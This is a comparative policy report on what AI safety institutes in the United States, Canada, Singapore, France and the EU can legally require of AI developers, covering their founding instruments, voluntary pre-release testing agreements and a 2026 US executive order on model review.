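# What AI safety institutes can require of developers: the United States, Canada, Singapore, France and the European Union compared

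## The five bodies and the kinds of authority they can have

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for a government. The United States, Canada, Singapore and France each have one. In the European Union (EU), the AI Office does the same work and also enforces the EU's law on AI, the AI Act. The four national institutes can test a model before its release only if its developer, the company that built it, consents. They can recommend changes to the model but cannot order them. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, a regulator that since 2 August 2026 has had the power to demand access to a model, order changes and impose fines.

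### From Bletchley to Seoul

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the idea of an AI safety institute to the United Kingdom. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. Over the following months it turned the taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, which it announced in November 2023, the month it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute at the same time.

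Governments at the summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. It used the term mainly for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, and it named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. A frontier model is therefore one of the most capable at a given time, and those from 2023 have long since been surpassed.

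Japan set up an institute in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in an international network. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that the founding statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. The statement suggested only that members might coordinate research, share information and develop tests together, and it put no duty on developers. It did push governments to create institutes. France had none at the time, and LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025) treats the French body, which the government launched in January 2025, as fulfilling a promise made in Seoul.

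### The five bodies

The US center, which has had three names, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's web page under the center's current name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for abilities that could endanger national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It helps industry write voluntary standards. It also assesses American and foreign AI systems, looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems, develops testing methods with the defense and intelligence agencies, and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

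The voluntary agreements allow pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before its developer releases it. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the agreements the center announced in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover both this and assessment after release. If testers find a problem before release, the developer can still delay or change the model before the public uses it. Testing after release may come too late for that, but it may not require the developer's permission. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the center could assess it without Z.ai's agreement.

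The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute dates from November 2024 and is part of the federal industry department. It started with C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. It has two research streams. The research organization CIFAR funds Canadian and foreign experts to study AI safety, and the National Research Council carries out government-directed projects on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents. The institute has also signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer, on research and testing. It describes its goal as making sure that governments can "understand and act on the risks" of advanced AI, which leaves action to governments. Its newest funding, C$2 million in December 2026, is also for research, this time on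 cyber defense (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

In May 2024, Singapore's government designated an existing national research center, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's AI safety institute. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* names the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government board, as the agency in overall charge, responsible for baseline policy and dealings with other countries. The institute mostly designs and runs tests, often with partners abroad. With the Canadian institute, it examined whether language models that grade other models' answers judge consistently across languages, and with South Korea's institute, it studied whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* describes what the institute offers policymakers as "science-based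 input".

France built the loosest structure of the five. INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit of experts on digital regulation. In its announcement, published in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, the government ruled out any new legal structure. It put the general secretariat for defense and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise in charge. According to LNE (2025), INESIA's missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, secure advanced models and support regulation. LeMagIT expected it to deliver mainly advisory opinions.

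The European Commission (2024) established the AI Office within its directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology. The Commission's organization chart shows that the office has an AI Safety unit, a Regulation and Compliance unit, and other units that promote research and innovation. The office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, the EU's legal category for models that can do a wide range of tasks. This category includes far more than frontier models. Developers of the most capable models in it have extra duties, because EU law presumes that these models carry "systemic risk". The presumption starts at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the number of calculations used to train the model.

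### The 2024 typology

Araujo, Fort and Guest published their survey in October 2024, when seven jurisdictions had such bodies. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical bodies inside government with no regulatory powers, and they concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, leaving wider AI policy to others. Their research, standards work and cooperation with other groups centered on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Araujo and colleagues saw the lack of regulatory powers as an advantage, because an institute that issues no orders can stay small and expert, avoid much of the procedure that fair enforcement requires, and keep out of political fights over a valuable industry.

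The paper set the other four bodies apart from the first wave. The AI Office was as old as the first-wave institutes but had a regulator's mandate. The Canadian and Singaporean bodies looked potentially similar to those institutes, but there was too little public information to tell. The paper suggested that France might start a second wave that gave more weight to innovation.

Two years later, the Canadian and Singaporean bodies fit the first-wave description well. INESIA fits it less well, mainly because it works more closely with regulators. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) reports that INESIA's program for 2026 and 2027 has eleven projects, four of them in support of regulation. One of the four is meant to supply testing tools to the 16 or more national authorities that enforce the AI Act in France.

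It is debatable whether the AI Office should be grouped with the AI safety institutes. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think tank brief, argued that it "is not an AI Safety Institute". The brief noted that the Commission had designed the office around the AI Act and only later given it an institute's duties, and that its safety unit still had no head more than 104 days after the office's launch. It also warned that a body that enforces the law may struggle to win developers' trust, and suggested leaving risk assessment to a new scientific institution. Araujo and colleagues put more weight on what the office shares with the institutes: a unit for AI safety, evaluations as a core activity and a seat in the network. Both descriptions are accurate. The disagreement is over whether one body should both assess risks and enforce the law, as the AI Office does for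 developers in the EU.

### Three kinds of authority

A body with advisory authority can study AI systems, test them with the developer's consent, and make recommendations that no one is required to follow.

The Canadian institute's dealings with OpenAI in the spring of 2026 are an example. A shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February, and it then emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT, its chatbot, without alerting the police. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met the company's chief executive in March and warned that all options were on the table. On 10 April, Solomon said that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The institute's role was to examine and advise, while the minister made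 the threat. Araujo and colleagues suspect that consent often works this way, since a company that refuses a government tester risks stricter enforcement later.

A quasi-regulatory function is work that isn't binding in itself but that regulators, buyers or courts rely on. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, crashes new cars and rates them out of five stars. Most manufacturers in the United States take part willingly, CSIS points out, because safety helps sell cars. In AI the nearest equivalents are technical standards and codes of practice. NIST, for instance, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the US center's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", roughly the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task. Developers don't have to follow the guidance, but it would affect them if a large customer wrote it into a contract or a court used it to decide what a careful developer would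 have done. INESIA's tools for French regulators could have a similar indirect effect, since a regulator might one day base an order on their results.

Binding power is the legal power to give a developer orders backed by penalties. NHTSA has this power over carmakers. Besides giving cars star ratings, it sets national safety standards, and manufacturers may not sell new cars that fail them. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), contrasted this with AI, where the US government has largely trusted the industry to police itself.

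Of the five bodies, only the AI Office exercises binding power over developers. Variengien and Martinet (2024) noted in *AI Safety Institutes* that it can request information from developers and apply sanctions, and SCAI's *European AI Office* also lists the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. These powers formally belong to the Commission, and the office exercises them on its behalf. The office also helps to draw up codes of practice, which is a quasi-regulatory function. Since one body can hold several kinds of authority at once, the three kinds are best understood as descriptions of particular tasks.

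### Names and powers

A body's name is a poor guide to its authority. The US center dropped the word "safety" in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its primary role more or less the same. The next change in wording altered even less. In September 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains, the order gave the new term the meaning that the old one already had in federal law. NIST's November 2026 list of the center's six tasks matches the one in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, from June 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".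 The center's agreements with developers were voluntary under both lists.

Elsewhere the names mislead in other ways. The Canadian institute has the acronym CAISI, which was also the US center's from June 2025 until the latest change. France's "national institute" has no legal existence of its own, while the body with the plainest title, the AI Office, is the one with a regulator's powers. Six questions are a better guide to what a body can make a developer do:

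1. What created it? A statute can confer powers that a minister's announcement cannot, and it is usually harder to undo.
2. Can it compel access to a model? Without that power, a tester sees what the developer chooses to share. Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse* (2026), an interview-style account of a press conference by the head of Inria, describes evaluation as a utopia for as long as developers withhold such things as a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Sportisse's answer is to build tests good enough that developers want to talk to the testers.
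3. Can it act on a finding? A body may discover a dangerous ability and have no power except to report it.
4. Who else can act? A minister, another department or a separate regulator may hold the power that the institute lacks.
5. Who can overrule it? All five bodies answer to someone, who may be able to redirect their work or hold back their results.
6. Do developers change what they do? A regulator may leave its powers unused, and a developer may fix a problem that no law obliged it to fix.

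## The legal act behind each body

None of the five bodies is a legal person, meaning an organization that can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The French body brings together several existing ones, and each of the others is part of a larger host. A developer that signs a contract with one of the five is legally contracting with the host or the state behind it, and has to sue that party if it has a grievance.

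The five bodies differ more in their founding instruments, meaning the statutes, orders, decisions or announcements that created them. A practical way to compare these instruments is by who could abolish each body or change its mission, and what act that would require.

### The United States: three names and no statute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. Two days later the Commerce Department announced that it would establish an AI Safety Institute through NIST.

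The Commerce Department founded the US institute through its own announcement. Biden's order gave the department a list of duties, and the department presented the institute as a means of supporting them (Department of Commerce, 2023). MeriTalk therefore overstates the legal link when it credits the order with creating the institute.

The institute's first mission covered standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers to study emerging risks. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary from the same day, also lists work on algorithmic discrimination and on AI that preserves privacy. The department planned to involve universities, industry and civil society, and to align its work with that of allied institutes such as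 Britain's.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump called Biden's policy an attempt "to paralyze this industry".

The institute outlived the order it was meant to support because its existence had never depended on that order. It was a unit of NIST, which has its own statute. Congress had also given NIST work on AI before Biden took office. The notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* record that the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added section 278h-1 to federal law. That section makes NIST responsible for supporting AI standards and measurement. A president would need Congress to end this work altogether, but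 only the commerce secretary to change the unit that does it.

Secretary Howard Lutnick made such a change by press release on 3 June 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced plans to "reform" the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, kept the center inside NIST and set out a new mission.

Testing and voluntary standards are in both the 2023 and the 2025 missions, so FedScoop's judgment that the primary role stayed more or less the same holds for that work. The rest changed a good deal. The 2025 list no longer covers authenticating AI-generated content, discrimination or privacy, and it adds assessments of adversaries' AI systems and of "the state of international AI competition". In 2023 the department planned to coordinate with fellow institutes abroad, whereas the center's first task abroad in 2025 was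 to guard American technology against foreign regulation.

This change mattered to developers even though the center could not compel them before or after it. A company that had prepared for questions about bias or the labeling of synthetic images could now expect the center to concentrate on national security.

The third name followed from Executive Order 14434 on "Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. By 12 October news reports were using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Besides changing the term for AI, the new name puts innovation ahead of standards. Apart from vocabulary, the main change to the mission is that NIST now promises cooperation with "NIST staff",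 where the 2025 statement named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The same order could not change the statutory definition of "artificial intelligence". Congress wrote that definition, and only Congress can change it, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Trump therefore used the existing definition and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress to consider. The order also leaves existing regulations, contracts and grants as they are, according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.

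*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has predicted that Congress will not adopt the president's term. Even the State Department uses both terms on a single web page. The statutory term remains in place after the order, while the center's second name, which no statute protected, lasted about sixteen months.

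The center's place in the government has been as easy to change as its name. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center. The White House was also planning to have three of the center's senior officials report to those two. Congress had never specified whom the center should report to, so it had no rule to enforce.

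In the United States, the commerce secretary could abolish the center or rewrite its mission with a statement, and the president could do so with an order. Congress could make this harder by attaching conditions to NIST's budget, or prevent it by passing one of the bills that would write the center into law.

The center can still enter into agreements. NIST lists a research and development agreement between the center and OpenMined, a nonprofit organization, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration on evaluating AI when the government buys it. A 1986 law allows federal laboratories to sign research agreements like the one with OpenMined. The center signs them as part of NIST, and the obligations are the government's, so they would not lapse merely because a secretary renamed the center.

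### Canada: one institute, three organizations

Canada's government promised money for an institute in its April 2024 budget, before deciding what kind of body to create. *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article from that period, considered the options. Placing the institute inside a single department would limit its reach, though that might be enough if its only job was to pass findings to policymakers. Partnerships with other federal and provincial departments would extend its reach and give it access to data that departments rarely share.

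The most ambitious option was to give the institute enforcement powers, such as the power to block the release of an unsafe system or compel a company to provide its model. According to the article, Canada lacked the legislation for this. The most likely source of such powers was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before Parliament, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

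The Canadian government created its institute without legislation. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible for industry, launched it on 12 November 2024. The founding instrument was his announcement, backed by the budget. Because the institute is part of the industry department, it has no legal personality apart from the federal government.

The two organizations that run the Canadian institute's research streams do have legal personality. CIFAR is a charity outside the government, and the National Research Council is a federal corporation with its own act of Parliament. A developer that agrees to take part in the institute's work may therefore be dealing with the federal government, the council or CIFAR, depending on who runs the project. The developer has reason to establish which one before sharing anything confidential, because a promise of secrecy from one does not automatically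 bind the others.

The responsible minister or the cabinet could close the institute or give it a new mission by a simple decision, but neither could do the same to its research partners. Abolishing the National Research Council would take an act of Parliament, and CIFAR has its own board. To stop CIFAR's part of the work early, the government would have to end or renegotiate the agreement that funds it. Dividing the work this way gives the research modest protection that the institute lacks. Both research streams still depend on federal money, so a government could end them by letting the funding run out.

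### Singapore: a university center with a second job

Singapore's AI safety institute began as the Digital Trust Centre, which opened at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022 with a founding grant that CFG puts at S$50 million. The government designated it the national AI safety institute in May 2024. According to CFG, its work in that role covers testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, and "content assurance", which means making it clear where and how AI has generated content.

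Both steps were administrative, and neither gave the center any authority over companies. The center is part of the university, which the government converted from a statutory body into a company in 2006. The university employs the researchers and is the party to their contracts. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency in charge, is a separate legal entity with its own statute.

Because the center and the designation have different origins, either could end without the other. The government could withdraw the title at any time and give it to another organization, and the center would continue as a university research group. The university could close or reorganize the center, subject to its promises to funders, and the government would then have to find another host for the institute. The government would in practice need the university's cooperation to change the mission, but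 it can usually count on that because it provides much of the money.

The designation changes little about a developer's legal position. Handing a model to the center is a research collaboration with a university. Any assurance about how the government will use the results has to come from the government.

### France: four existing bodies

France had started to organize its evaluators before it announced INESIA. In 2024 CFG listed a French "AI Evaluation Center", dated July 2024 and run by Inria and LNE. The government then added its specialists in cybersecurity (ANSSI) and digital regulation (PEReN). Clara Chappaz, the junior minister for AI, inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before France hosted an international AI summit in Paris.

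Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) reports the economy ministry's reasons for creating the institute. France wanted to support AI in sensitive fields such as medicine and education, which required tools to guarantee the technology's security, and it wanted to join the international network of institutes. Neither aim required a new legal structure, and the government founded the institute by announcement.

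Two authorities steer INESIA, and one of its four members was already attached to each. ANSSI belongs to the general secretariat for defense and national security, which works for the prime minister, and PEReN belongs to the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Neither ANSSI nor PEReN is a legal person separate from the state.

Inria and LNE are public establishments with legal personality, their own governing boards and other work. LNE, for instance, has a long-standing testing business and says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over some fifteen years. The steering authorities can coordinate the two bodies, but neither authority manages them as it would its own staff.

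INESIA itself cannot sign a testing contract. A developer that wanted LNE to examine a model would contract with LNE, under LNE's rules on confidentiality and liability. If ANSSI did the work, the developer would contract with the French state.

The two steering authorities could shift INESIA's priorities by agreeing on a new work program, and the government could dissolve it with another announcement. If it did, the four members would remain, along with nearly all of the people who do INESIA's testing, because each member has a legal basis that predates INESIA. Parliament set up LNE in its present form by statute in 1978.

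### The European Union: a decision and a regulation

The AI Office has two legal foundations. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the AI Act became law. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the act that June, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 64 of the act requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise and capabilities in AI "through the AI Office" and requires member states to help the office with its tasks.

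The EU's AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, and references to the office in the act are to be read as references to the Commission. Article 64 does not make the office an agency. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. It requires the Commission to entrust that work to the office, without limiting the Commission's freedom to organize itself.

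Because the powers belong to the Commission, a developer that wants to challenge an order must sue the Commission in the EU's courts, as companies do in competition cases. It could not escape the order by arguing that the AI Office lacks legal personality. Officials in the office investigate and prepare decisions, but a decision to fine a company carries the Commission's full authority.

Abolishing the office would take a different legal act from abolishing its powers. The Commission could rename the office, divide it or move it to another directorate-general by its own decision. Article 64 would still require the Commission to have the office's work done, and the Commission would keep the power to enforce the act. Only the Parliament and the Council could remove that power, by amending the act, and they would normally need a proposal from the Commission to do so.

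This arrangement protects developers as well as the office. Because the act sets out what the Commission may demand, the Commission cannot demand more by rewriting the office's mission the way Lutnick rewrote the US center's.

### Statute, decision, contract or coordination

A government that wants an institute quickly will prefer to create it by executive decision. The US Commerce Department announced its institute two days after Biden's order. The AI Act entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. Canada would probably have had no institute in 2024 if it had waited for its AI bill, which never passed.

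An executive decision also lets a government correct its course. Developers' models change much faster than legislation, and a mission that made sense in 2023 may suit later models badly. There is also a democratic argument, which can be used to defend Lutnick's statement. Voters who elect a government with a different AI policy can reasonably expect its institute to follow that policy.

The American center shows the drawback of a body that the executive can change on its own. In under three years it has had three names and two substantially different missions, all without a vote in Congress. Such changes are likely to do the most damage to work that takes years to produce results, such as developing reliable tests or persuading a company that its secrets are safe. Developers also have more reason to lobby, because a company that dislikes what the center does has to persuade only the commerce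 secretary or the White House, whereas one that wants the EU's powers cut back has to persuade the Commission, the Parliament and the member states.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, notes that no law sets out the center's responsibilities. It argues that codifying them in statute would partly insulate the center from politics and make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate. The added stability might also help the center attract staff.

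This argument is persuasive up to a point, but a statute protects only what its text covers. The article also notes that nobody at the leading AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the center. A law that merely listed the center's present tasks could make it permanent but would not create such an obligation. It also would not necessarily have prevented the White House from removing the center's new director in April 2026, or the administration from halting publication of the center's model assessments in June. To prevent those actions, Congress would have had to include rules on appointments and publication.

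Statutes are also slow to correct. The EU reduced this problem by allowing the Commission to adjust some details itself, such as the computing threshold for systemic risk. Only the legislature can change the core duties and penalties.

A research contract offers a different kind of protection. Scientists in a university center work for the university, so a new minister cannot reassign them or rewrite their job descriptions. The university can also hire outside civil service rules, which helps it compete with AI companies for staff.

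The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the U.S. Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development center, which a university, nonprofit or company would run under a long-term government contract. It argues that no existing federal institution combines the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth. The new center would build on the NIST center's expertise.

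A body that rests on a contract is most vulnerable at renewal, when a government that has lost interest can decline to sign again. Agreements for American laboratories of this type run for at most five years at a time. A contract is also an unlikely basis for binding power. If Singapore decided to make model inspections compulsory, it would more likely give that power to a statutory authority, such as the Infocomm Media Development Authority, than to a university.

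Coordination, the French choice, is the easiest arrangement to set up and to undo. It uses existing expertise immediately, and CFG similarly says that institutes formed from older bodies can benefit from established processes. In 2024, however, CFG thought that institutes built from scratch, such as Britain's, were moving faster. Singapore was an exception, since it had repurposed an existing center and had already red-teamed a frontier model (deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses).

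The drawback of coordination is that each member has its own superiors and priorities. When a developer releases an important model at short notice, INESIA depends on its members' willingness to put other work aside. A single institute with its own staff can assign people to the job.

The EU's combination avoids part of the trade-off. The Commission can reorganize the office by executive decision, as freely as Lutnick could reorganize the US center, but the power over developers comes from a statute, which a reorganization would not change. In the United States, NIST's research and standards work on AI also has a statutory basis and would survive the center's abolition, but that statute gives NIST no authority over developers.

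| Body | Founding instrument | Host | Legal person behind it | Who could end it or change its mission, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Commerce Department announcement, 1 November 2023; new mission by secretary's statement, 3 June 2025 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | US government | Commerce secretary, by statement; president, by order |
| Canadian institute | Minister's announcement, 12 November 2024 | Industry department, with research at CIFAR and the National Research Council | Federal government; CIFAR or the council for projects they run | Minister or cabinet, by decision |
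| Singapore institute | University center, June 2022; government designation, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | The university | Government, by withdrawing the designation; university, by closing the center |
| INESIA | Government announcement, 31 January 2025 | None of its own; the defense and security secretariat and the enterprise directorate steer it | French state for ANSSI and PEReN; Inria and LNE for themselves | Government, by announcement |
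| AI Office | Commission decision, 24 January 2024; Article 64 of the AI Act | A directorate-general of the Commission | European Union, acting through the Commission | Commission, by decision, for the office's structure; Parliament and Council, by amending the act, for its powers |

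## Testing a model by agreement

The four national institutes can only ask developers for unreleased models. The developer decides whether to sign an agreement, which models to hand over and how early to do it.

A serious test often requires more than the public version of a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block them. Testing with these safeguards in place shows how well they work, but it may not show what the model could do for someone who got around them. To find that out, testers want a version without the safeguards while the developer still has time to act on the results. If the model's weights are private, only the developer can supply that version.

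### The US agreements

The US institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

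NIST presented the tests as building on Biden's executive order and on developers' voluntary commitments to his administration. Trump revoked the order less than five months later. The agreements survived, but the center renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, a policy program that Trump announced in July 2025. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the plan made the center the lead for national security assessments. The plan also directed regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. A developer that agrees to a voluntary test therefore has to consider whether the results might reach an agency that does have power over it.

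On 5 May 2026 the center announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing in more detail than the 2024 announcement did. Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts that the center convenes from several agencies.

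The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This is useful for questions about weapons, because a tester may need classified information to judge whether a model's answer is correct.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models not yet released. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements. The announcement does not list the models or developers, so readers can tell from the figure that companies hand models over, but can tell little about how thoroughly the center tested them.

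The three new agreements brought the number of participating developers to five. Meta was not among them, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part.

The public knows little about the terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of the US Congress, notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The May 2026 announcement gives no minimum period of access before release and does not define which models a developer has to submit. It also does not specify whether the developer must wait for results, whether the center may publish them, or how either side can end the agreement. The length of access matters because testers who receive a model two days before its launch can do little more than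 spot checks, while testers with two months can look for problems that the developer missed.

Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. The center offers them feedback. Since Lutnick designated it the industry's main point of contact for testing, it also gives them a single place to deal with the government. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

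Anthropic kept its agreement during a dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. The dispute led to two lawsuits. Insurance Journal (2026) warned on 5 May that the dispute might complicate any testing agreement with the Commerce Department. The center nevertheless counted Anthropic among the companies whose agreements it had renegotiated.

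### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model good at finding weaknesses in cyber defenses. The company gave it to selected partners first so they could strengthen their systems before wider release. By early May the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release, Tom's Hardware reported. Trump then called off signing a first version of an executive order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

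The order he signed on 2 June 2026 is voluntary for developers. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. **A classified benchmark.** Officials develop a secret set of tests for a model's advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order itself contains no threshold.
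2. **A decision by the NSA director.** A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. **Early access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". Requirements on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
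4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organizations that will get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The third step is government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which can come much later, so the government might see a model earlier than those reports suggest. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms of the order.

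Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, and it gives developers no enforceable rights. If officials kept a model for longer than 30 days, the developer would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

The order neither names the US center nor assigns it a task. Three officials lead the work: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. They must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The NSA director decides whether a particular model is covered, and the list of those to consult on that decision does not include NIST. Four weeks before the order, NIST had described its center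 as the industry's main point of contact for testing.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that with an intelligence agency in charge, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets a secret threshold, and will have no chance to comment on the threshold as they could on an ordinary federal standard. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give their models to an American spy agency. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers who take part may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own attempts to break it. The government would then hold a concentrated store of sensitive information that hackers would want to steal.

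The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers act as independent assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since nobody outside the process can currently tell who qualifies. This would give NIST a defined role, but neither proposal would require a developer to submit a model.

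### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August 2026 and briefed companies on it three days later. The day before the briefing, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but would not describe its contents. As of the morning of the briefing, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, even though the order called for a framework designed "with AI developers". Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

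More than a month later, the White House had not published it. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. The public therefore learns about participation mostly from the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

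The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In October, CNA relayed a report that the US center "plays a role" in the framework, but did not explain what the role was. The center may do most of the technical testing or only advise those who do it. Because the framework is secret, a developer outside the process cannot tell which agency would handle its model.

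Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of cyber tests could help attackers and would let developers train models to pass. But *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that this does not justify hiding basic definitions and criteria. It adds that if the government approves a model by a secret process, outsiders cannot tell a sound test from a political favor. The same doubt arises when the government objects to a model.

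### Whether developers can really refuse

Homeland Security News Wire's article also warns that the framework could become as prescriptive as a licensing system. Ropes & Gray argues in more detail that when most companies in an industry join a voluntary program, customers, investors and courts may start to expect any careful company to participate. A developer that stayed out might then face suspicion and, if its model caused harm, find it harder to defend itself in court.

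This could happen, but the framework's secrecy makes it less likely. A court cannot easily hold a developer to criteria that the court cannot read, and customers cannot favor participants if companies don't have to reveal whether they took part. At most, a court or customer could ask whether the developer submitted its model for testing.

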